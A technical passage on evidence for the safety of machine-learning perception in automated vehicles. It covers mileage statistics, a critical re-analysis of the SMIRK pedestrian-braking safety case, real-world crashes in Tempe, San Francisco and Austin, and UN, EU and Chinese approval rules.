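More importantly for a release decision, Waymo combines the results of many software versions. A version used for a month at 4 million miles a week covers about 17 million miles. Even with no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 0.17 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark. This evidence would also be available only after the release.

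A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything engineers know about a car before it starts driving. The contributor argues that it would be more realistic to ask how much the miles add to existing confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's fatality rate is half the human rate, but fear that it might otherwise be ten times the human rate. After 30 million miles without a death, their confidence rises to 99.5%. If the rate they fear is only one and a half times the human rate, their confidence rises to just under 93%. Prior knowledge greatly reduces the mileage needed to rule out a very dangerous car, but does little to help rule out one slightly worse than human drivers.

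Testing directly for very low accident rates remains unaffordable even when the test is measured in labelled frames instead of miles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) converts a tolerable rate of fatal accidents into a number of test frames and estimates the cost at between 1.2 trillion and 518,000 trillion euros. The range is so wide because the calculation multiplies many uncertain factors.

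A test set is most efficient when engineers combine it with a separate count of how often the car meets a given hazard. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) multiplies an upper bound on the failure rate per obstacle by an upper bound on the number of obstacles per mile. For example, a detector might miss none of 30,000 obstacles, and the recording cars might meet 40 such obstacles in a million miles. With 97.5% confidence in each bound, and so at least 95% in both together, the detector misses at most 0.012% of obstacles and the car meets at most 54 per million miles. The detector therefore misses at most 0.67 obstacles per 100 million miles. Establishing the same bound by driving alone would take about 450 million miles without a failure.

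This saving requires the 30,000 obstacles to be a random sample of those on the road. If the team selected them some other way and can support only the combined bound of 0.6%, the limit rises to about 33 missed obstacles per 100 million miles.

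## A pedestrian braking system followed from hazard to test result

SMIRK is an experimental pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its machine learning component, following AMLAS from the hazards to the final test. They concluded that the component meets all its requirements, but the published counts behind their percentages only partly support this conclusion.

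SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object, and software calculates how soon the car will hit it.
2. If the time is less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used detector.
3. If YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules excludes physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.
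5. If nothing speaks against it, the car brakes with full force.

### Two hazards and six requirements

The project's hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

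The team chose a very narrow operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear lane markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Within this domain, the component has to meet six performance requirements:

- It recognises at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
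- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images (0.1%) within 80 metres.
- In 99% of all sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It locates pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

Borg and colleagues adapted most of these from the pedestrian-crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues and took the 93% from an example in AMLAS. The 80-metre range fits the system, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages are less closely connected to the hazards. At ten images a second, one false detection per 1,000 images amounts to 36 for every hour the detector is active. The paper does not estimate how often the radar would activate the detector or how many ghost brakings would be acceptable.

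### Scenarios divided by pedestrian

The team ran the same 616 scenarios with each of the simulator's eight human figures, for a total of 4,928 scenarios. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds (1 to 4 m/s), seven angles and ten starting distances (10 to 100 metres). In the other 56, the figure moves parallel to the road, towards the car or away from it. The car is stationary throughout, and its camera records ten images a second. Another 100 scenarios show grey geometric shapes crossing the road, as examples of objects that should not trigger the brakes.

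The team's data requirements call for pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running. But none of the recorded scenarios shows a pedestrian standing still, because the slowest speed is 1 m/s.

The team divided the figures and shapes among the three AMLAS data sets:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | cylinder |
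| Internal test data | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Held-back test set | woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

The detector was therefore given no images of children before the final test. This split is much stricter than a random one, which would have put nearly identical images of every figure in all three sets. But the road, the light and the 616 scenarios are the same in each set, so the held-back data test only whether the component handles new figures and shapes.

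The engineering company Semcon led the development of the component, with support from the research institute RISE. Engineers from Infotiv, another company in the same research project, ran the test on the held-back data. They had no part in developing the component.

### False detections in the internal test

The internal test data comprise 139,526 images. The detector missed only 173 pedestrians within 80 metres, but it made 444 false detections in the 105,588 images within that range. That is a rate of 0.42% per image, more than four times the limit of 0.1%. In most of these cases, it mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians.

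The 0.42% figure understates the problem because it divides the false detections by all images, almost all of which show a pedestrian. The published counts imply that only 4,095 of the images within 80 metres show no pedestrian. The detector mistook a shape for a pedestrian in about 430 of these, or roughly one in ten. If half the test images had shown shapes, the figure for the same detector would have been about 5%. On the road, a cone in the car's path would appear in 40 images during the last four seconds of the approach, and the detector would probably report a pedestrian in several of them.

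The anomaly detector, a neural network that compresses the part of the image around the detected object by about 97% and then reconstructs it, solved this problem. Because it learned to do this only from training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar objects poorly, and SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. With this check, false detections within 80 metres fell from 444 to 13, or 0.012% per image. The check rejected every shape, and the remaining 13 were real pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the labelled ones.

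The anomaly detector hardly affected the detection of real pedestrians in this test, raising the number of misses within 80 metres only from 173 to 193. However, SMIRK has a rule that a rejected object stays rejected, so if the anomaly detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian in a single image, SMIRK ignores that person for the rest of the encounter.

### Results on the held-back data

The held-back test set comprises 208,884 images. The table compares the results with the limits, for the detector alone and with the anomaly detector:

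| Requirement | Limit | Internal, alone | Internal, with anomaly detector | Held-back, alone | Held-back, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
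| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first two rows are out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3% in the first row on the held-back data.

The last row contradicts the conclusion that the component meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. The paper does not explain the difference, and one number may be a misprint. If the written requirement is correct, neither version of the component passes the held-back test. The detector alone makes too many false detections, and with the anomaly detector it misses pedestrians too many times in a row.

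The misses also cluster. With the anomaly detector, the component missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If these misses had been independent, about 0.4% of the sequences would have contained two or more, rather than 2.3%.

Infotiv also scored nine slices of the data, the first of which is the whole set. The miss rates below follow from the published counts and leave out images without a pedestrian:

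| Slice | Missed, detector alone | Missed, with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running (3 m/s or faster) | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 16% | 22% |
| Men | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Women | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Children | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome slice. Most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements. At 80 metres, a child 1.2 metres tall is about 13 pixels high in SMIRK's camera images. Within 80 metres, the component found 99.4% of the children, so it meets the limits for them.

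The results for men are more worrying. The only man in the held-back data is the construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, but adding the anomaly detector raised that number to 2,600. At least 2,591 of these misses happened within 50 metres, because the child accounts for 249 of the 2,927 misses at that range and the woman for at most 87. He appears in about 29,000 images within 50 metres, so the component missed him in about 8.9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, which the paper checks for children but not for men.

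The anomaly detector, which the team added to reject objects such as cones, also rejected a man dressed for roadworks, most likely because his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wear. The internal test did not reveal this problem, so keeping some figures out of development entirely was worthwhile.

The test has only three pedestrians, even though they appear in more than 200,000 images. If the three were a random sample of pedestrians and the component had recognised them all without difficulty, it could still fail on up to 63% of new pedestrians, by the formula for a perfect score, (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05.

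### Braking in the simulator

The team then tested the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios with a moving car, of which 25 had pedestrians and 13 had shapes. The team also repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values. SMIRK passed a pedestrian scenario if it started to brake, and a shape scenario if it did not.

By this criterion, SMIRK passed every test. It never braked for a shape, and in all 25 pedestrian scenarios it braked as soon as the radar's estimated time to collision fell below four seconds. It avoided a collision in 23 of them. In one of the remaining two, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. That test still counted as a pass because the criterion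 requires braking but not a useful reduction in speed.

The short distance does not fully explain the second collision. Slowing from 11 to 3.1 m/s within 15 metres requires a deceleration of at least 3.7 m/s². At that deceleration, the car would have hit the running woman at about 12 m/s. The brakes therefore seem to have acted much too late. SMIRK reacted to the radar without delay, so the cause may lie in the radar or the brakes.

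These tests were less independent than the test on the held-back data. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios use the man in business clothes, who also appears in the development data. The first three authors, one of them from Semcon, decided that SMIRK had passed the two tests of whether it can distinguish pedestrians from shapes.

### Pairs missing from the 25 scenarios

The pedestrian scenarios vary six conditions:

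- the pedestrian's appearance (six figures)
- the direction of movement (five angles)
- the distance from the car (three levels)
- the starting position across the road (three levels)
- the pedestrian's speed (three levels)
- the car's speed (three levels)

These give 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced them to 25 scenarios and state that these provide pairwise coverage. This is impossible, because six figures and five angles alone form 30 pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. The published list of scenarios covers 21 of the 30:

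| Number of scenarios | Towards the car | Diagonally towards | Across the road | Diagonally away | Away from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, casual | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, business casual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Woman, business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, business | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Child | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction worker | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The list covers 179 of the 216 pairs that the six conditions form, or 83%. The list gives the distance in scenario 10 as "left", which is counted here as "close".

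Six of the 37 missing pairs make sense to leave out, because a pedestrian who starts beside the road and either stands still or moves parallel to it will never be in the car's path. The other 31 seem possible, such as a slow pedestrian with a fast car, or the construction worker starting in the middle of the road. The paper mentions no rule that would exclude such pairs, so an assessor would have to look for one in the scenario scripts, which the team keeps in a public repository.

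The gaps matter most for pedestrians moving straight towards the car. The team tested this direction in only one scenario, in which the car hit the woman at almost full speed. They did not vary the figure, distance or speed, so the results cannot show whether the collision was an exception.

The 13 shape scenarios have a similar gap. The team lists "stationary" and "on the road" among the conditions to cover, but every shape in the published scenarios moves and starts beside the road. No test therefore shows whether SMIRK brakes for a stationary cone in its lane.

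Even some of the covered pairs are doubtful. In 13 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car's initial speed in the results is outside the range given in the list. Scenario 6, for instance, is listed with a fast car (15 to 20 m/s), but the car's initial speed in the results is 3.73 m/s.

### From the simulator to the road

SMIRK's labels come from the simulator, so the case provides no evidence about the errors human annotators make. Even exact labels can be misleading. In one example from the paper, the labelled box is much larger than the visible part of the pedestrian's body, probably because a single pixel is visible below the arm. The detector drew a smaller box, and the test counted it as a false detection.

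The images are also far more uniform than real ones. Apart from moving clouds, a scene contains only what the team's scripts put there. A detector that has learned to ignore a grey cylinder on an empty road may still mistake a signpost, a tree trunk or a large dog for a pedestrian. The radar is simplified too, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all shapes, so the system tests provide little evidence about how well a real radar would trigger the detector.

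Some design decisions work only because the domain is narrow. Once SMIRK rejects an object, the object stays rejected, which the team justifies by noting that each scenario contains only one object. On a real street, a pedestrian might step out from behind a cone that SMIRK has just rejected, and the software would have to recognise the pedestrian as a different object. Similarly, the slice for partly hidden pedestrians contains only people cut off by the edge of the image, because the domain has no parked vans or other objects that could hide them.

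A later data set, MoreSMIRK, adds 104 simulated sequences with several pedestrians. *PCICF* (2025) introduces it as a reference for finding similar crossings in real driving recordings, not as a test of SMIRK's braking.

The safety case is also limited to the machine learning component. In the project's repository, RISE assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262 and warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The software and the safety argument are public, but only AI Sweden's partners have access to the images, according to its *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*. Other researchers can recalculate the published percentages, but they would need the images or a licence for the simulator to find out why the anomaly detector rejected the construction worker.

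## Failures outside the test set and the evidence that supplements it

SMIRK rejected the construction worker in a simulator, but some cars on sale have a similar weakness. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, published results from night-time track tests of automatic emergency braking. Three cars drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road, and the testers varied its clothing and the street lighting. A Honda and a Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs, and a Subaru hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda performed worse when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on roadworkers' clothes, even though the strips make a person easier for a driver to see. A test set that showed pedestrians only in ordinary clothes would not have revealed this weakness.

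### Other countries, bad weather, rare objects and children

Researchers measure such weaknesses by testing a detector on data that differ from its training data in a known way. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) trained a lidar-based car detector on Waymo's US recordings and tested it on KITTI, which was recorded in Germany. Its average precision was 27.5 out of 100, compared with 73.5 for the same type of detector trained on KITTI.

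Much of the loss comes from differences in car size. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared five data sets in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* and found that these differences were the main obstacle. The average car is about 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high in KITTI, and 4.8 by 2.1 by 1.8 metres in Waymo's data. If a detector centres a box of the average American size exactly on an average German car, the intersection over union is 9.4 / 18.1 = 0.52. The test requires 0.7, so the car counts as missed although the detector found it. When Yang and colleagues corrected for the average car size, the score rose to 59.2 without any labelled German scenes.

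A drop in the score therefore doesn't measure the increase in danger. The oversized box extends about 45 centimetres beyond each end of the car, and a planner that relies on it leaves more room than necessary. A detector trained in Germany could make the opposite error in the United States. It might draw boxes that are too short around pickup trucks, and the planner would then pass too close to them.

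*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) added 15 kinds of disturbance to ordinary images, including fog, snow and motion blur. Standard detectors' scores fell to between 30% and 60% of their original values. Artificial snow does not cover a lens or hide lane markings the way real snow does, so these figures are better for comparing detectors than for predicting how one will perform in winter.

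Rare objects cause larger drops. CODA, a data set by Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), contains 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects each, such as a dog crossing the street. Detectors trained on large driving data sets reached an average recall of at most 12.8%. The researchers selected the scenes for their difficulty, and many of the objects belong to classes that the detectors were not trained to report. The low recall is therefore partly a result of the specification. If developers list only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as classes, a detector can work exactly as trained and still not report a dog.

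Every developer lists children among the pedestrians a detector must recognise, yet detectors miss them more often than adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which people had labelled the pedestrians' age, sex or skin tone. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children appear smaller at the same distance, which probably explains part of the gap, but the misses are no less dangerous. If children make up 5% of the pedestrians in a test set, this gap adds only one percentage point to the overall miss rate.

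### Failures in Tempe, San Francisco and Austin

When a car fails on the road, the tests may have omitted the scenario, the engineers may have specified the wrong behaviour for it, or the car may have passed a test of it and failed anyway. Official documents sometimes contain enough detail to determine which of these happened.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors registered her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. At that speed it covers 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² could have stopped it within 50 metres.

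The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but another rule then suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

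The scenario was wrongly specified. The system would have scored well on a test that checked only whether the sensors found an object. A test with labelled classes could have revealed the error, but only if someone had included pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk instead of adopting the designers' assumption about where people walk.

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but also hit her. According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over to clear the lane and dragged her about six metres. An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned found that the software had briefly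 detected her legs but not classified or tracked them.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise's tests probably did not include a collision that left a person underneath the car, though the recall report does not list the test scenarios. A pedestrian detector's test set would be unlikely to contain this case, because most recordings of dangerous encounters end at the collision, before the car has to decide what to do next.

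Waymo's failures to stop for school buses are harder to explain as an oversight, because every developer in the US knows that drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least five happened in November, after Waymo had updated the software.

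Waymo presumably tested the update before installing it. If so, the later violations suggest that the cars passed tests that did not cover enough arrangements of buses, lanes and driveways. The public documents do not show whether this happened, but they do suggest that a single entry such as "stopped school bus" in a list of scenarios provides little assurance.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through roadworks at speed. Roadworks are among the conditions that Schallau and colleagues left out of their scenario classes.

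### Good detection scores and bad driving

In Tempe, the sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the car still hit her. Researchers have studied how detection relates to driving performance by connecting detectors to a complete driving system. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this with 16 detectors in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. Average precision predicted driving performance less well than the nuScenes detection score, which also accounts for errors in position, size, direction and speed. This is plausible because a planner needs data on where a car is heading as well as on whether it is there.

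Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed measuring a detector by its effect on the planner. They run the same planning model twice, once with the labelled boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and compare the predicted positions of the car:

PKL = Σₜ KL( *p*(*x*ₜ | labelled boxes) ‖ *p*(*x*ₜ | detected boxes) )

Here *x*ₜ is the car's position at future time *t*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence is small when the missed object is a parked car behind a wall, which hardly affects the plan, and large when it is a pedestrian in the lane, which changes the plan a great deal.

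The measure inherits the planner's weaknesses. If the planning model ignores pedestrians at the kerb, a detector that misses all of them still gets a perfect score. Schreier and colleagues advise against relying only on such measures.

For systems that steer directly from camera images, the gap can be even wider. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove. When a model drives, each error changes the images the camera records next, whereas a recording follows the human driver's path whatever the model predicts.

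A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model makes a wrong decision with probability *ε* at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in the recordings. After its first mistake it is somewhere no recording covers, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong decisions is then about

*ε* · (1 + 2 + … + *T*) ≈ *ε* · *T*² / 2

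With *ε* = 0.1% and 100 steps, this gives about 5 wrong decisions, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. Real systems often recover, so the true number lies in between. A test on recorded frames measures *ε* but not the system's ability to recover.

### Known and unknown scenarios under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a fault, divides scenarios by whether engineers know them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous:

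| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The detector reliably finds an adult crossing by day | The detector often misses an adult in reflective clothing |
| Unknown | A carnival float that nobody listed, for which the car stops | A person under the car after a collision |

Engineers try to shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain, and the unknown hazardous area by searching for scenarios they have not thought of. Whether a scenario counts as known depends on who lists the scenarios. Residents of Tempe knew that people cross the street between crosswalks, but Uber had not accounted for it.

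A labelled test set works well for known scenarios. It can also expose an unknown weakness by chance if the recordings are a random sample of traffic, but not in situations the cars never recorded. The other sources of evidence fill some of these gaps.

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times with small changes, such as a child who starts running half a second later. It also captures how the car's decisions affect what it sees next. Its results depend on how realistic the simulator is, and few studies have checked this with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did so by repeating simulated pedestrian encounters on a track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

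Simulation was therefore useful for choosing track tests. But about 1 in 15 cases that looked safe in simulation was unsafe on the track, and the experiment was too small to estimate that share precisely. A safety case that relies on simulated passes needs a much better estimate for its own simulator.

A new standard, ISO/PAS 34506, gives manufacturers and authorities a common method for judging whether a simulator is good enough. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it assesses the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator that is accurate for braking on dry roads can be useless for testing cameras in rain.

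Track tests use real sensors and brakes. In 2019, the American Automobile Association tested four cars with a child dummy that ran out from between two parked cars. At 32 km/h, the cars hit it in 89% of the runs. This figure combines the effects of late detection, processing time and braking, so a detector's test report could not have supplied it. But testers can stage only a few scenarios, and a track lacks the clutter of a street. Manufacturers can also tune a car to a published test, just as developers can tune a detector to a test set they have seen.

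Road trials include scenarios that nobody listed, but a trial has to be very long to include the rare ones. It also has to cover the right routes and seasons, since a car tested during the summer holidays will meet few school buses. Safety drivers often take over before anyone can see what the software would have done. Engineers then have to replay the event in simulation, and the result depends on the simulator.

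**Runtime detection of unfamiliar input** compares each image with the training data while the car is driving and raises an alarm if the two differ too much, as SMIRK's anomaly detector does. If such a monitor caught most unseen encounters and the car then always reacted safely, the combined bound on the failure rate would be much lower.

False alarms make it difficult to rely on a monitor that flags unfamiliar encounters. Suppose 500 of 100,000 encounters are of an unfamiliar type. A monitor that flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others raises 475 justified alarms and 4,975 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is justified. If the car braked for every alarm, the unnecessary braking would itself be a hazard.

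Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's mistakes, rather than by whether it flags unfamiliar images. A monitor that flags only unfamiliar images would raise a needless alarm when the detector handles an unusual street correctly, and would stay silent when the detector misses a pedestrian on an ordinary one.

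**In-service monitoring** covers the actual roads and software, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. It also works faster for large fleets. If a failure happens once per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has a 98% chance of encountering it in the first week. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 500 miles a week would take 20 weeks on average to encounter it.

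A failure can go unrecorded. A detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box, and if the pedestrian steps back, there is no collision or hard braking to record either. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations independently of Waymo's own monitoring. US developers also have to report crashes to the regulator, and NHTSA (2026) has asked to extend this duty for three years with reduced requirements. Crash reports alone would miss most violations like those in Austin, because a car can pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone.

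### Changes after release

Every kind of evidence becomes less relevant as traffic changes. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians and 5% of people on electric scooters. If scooter riders make up 1% of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.15%. If their share grows to 10%, the miss rate rises almost fourfold, to 0.59%, even though the software is the same.

Engineers can detect this kind of drift by counting how often the fleet meets each listed type of road user and comparing the shares with those in the test set. The count relies on the detector, which overlooks scooter riders more often than other people. Annotators would get a better estimate by periodically searching a sample of whole images. The car itself can also change. A replacement windscreen can distort the camera image, and a lens can become scratched over several years.

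Software updates again raise the question of which version the evidence describes. According to a UN background document on AI, as summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems in regulated vehicles do not learn continuously in the field. Retraining creates a new version that the manufacturer has to verify, validate and assess again before a controlled update. This rule prevents a car's behaviour from drifting away from its test results through learning in use, but every update needs new evidence, including evidence that the new version has kept its old abilities.

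### Approval under the UN rules

The UN vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ legally. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

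Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one fifth of them object within six months.

Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operational design domain. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, monitor its vehicles after release, and pass an audit of its safety management system, the organisation and procedures by which it finds and controls risks. Authorities check whether the scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data because no single method is enough.

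The rules set few fixed thresholds for passing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft GTR. One of the draft's qualitative requirements is that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

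UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, includes a numerical model of a careful driver responding to a car that cuts in. This driver perceives the risk in 0.4 seconds, reacts after another 0.75 seconds and brakes at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. Ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force, the driver would stop from 60 km/h in about 37 metres. Engineers could derive a detection range from this distance, but to derive one from "competent and careful" they would first have to decide what such a driver does.

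According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom has proposed guidance that would require manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply that standard. Until authorities agree on which explanations are acceptable, two manufacturers could benchmark against quite different drivers. The forum may adopt a guidance document for both texts in March 2027.

NHTSA seems to want more precision for the United States. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview reprinted by Claims Journal that the agency plans tests of "behavioral competencies" that would let a manufacturer know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Such tests would make results easier to compare. But every manufacturer would know them in advance, so a pass would be weaker evidence about situations the tests don't cover. A safety case can address those situations if the assessor is able to judge it. Using fixed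 tests as a minimum and a safety case for everything else would combine the advantages of both.

China's first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves in at least some conditions takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). It too uses a qualified and attentive human driver as the benchmark.

### Training and test data in the approval rules

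Labelled data have no prominent place in the UN approach. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the contents of the draft GTR: performance of the driving task, interaction with users, safety management, the test environment, the safety case and monitoring, with no separate item for training or test data. A manufacturer would most naturally present a detector's test results as evidence in the safety case, and the assessor would then have to ask where the labels and thresholds came from.

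Assessors may not be well prepared for this. Approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a March 2025 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI: Proposal to establish an informal working group*. In January 2026, the resulting UN group reported progress on definitions and a collection of use cases (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*, 2026). Canada's representative cautioned that the field was not yet mature enough for regulation. WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, had already submitted a *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

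The lists of road users and scenarios in the regulations have an effect similar to a class list for annotators. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. According to GlobalAutoRegs, other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question, but a developer who trains a detector needs an answer, because the annotators have to know whether to label a dog.

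*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for training, validation and test data. These requirements do not apply directly to cars, because Article 2 exempts vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval law from most of the act, including Article 10. The EU only has to take the requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

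### European approval and undisclosed evidence

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The recitals of Regulation 2022/1426 call for a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, criteria for judging simulation results and reports on vehicles in use. Unlike the draft GTR, the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about four years for a thousand vehicles driving 20 hours a day.

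Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises the regulation for allowing vehicles to be approved while the uncertainty remains unresolved. Authorities limit where the car may drive, test the behaviour of the whole system instead of its components, and rely on road tests and surveillance after the sale. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuing experiment.

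The arithmetic supports the description, because no affordable amount of testing before release can establish a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Whether a system meets that rate must therefore be established partly on the road, after approval. This does not mean approval should wait, since human drivers also kill people in the meantime. But the people who share the road with the cars have not agreed to take part, which is a strong reason to let them see the evidence.

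Regulators do not always publish the evidence behind an approval. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Because the system requires a human driver to pay attention, it counts as driver assistance and falls outside Regulation No. 185. In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report that RDW refuses to explain publicly how it evaluated the system or why it considers it safe. RDW argues that an explanation would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails show that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024.

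Reuters had earlier reported that Tesla gave several European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures and had done its own extensive testing on tracks and public roads. It did not say how it had measured performance or safety. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests covered enough encounters, or which conditions were missing.

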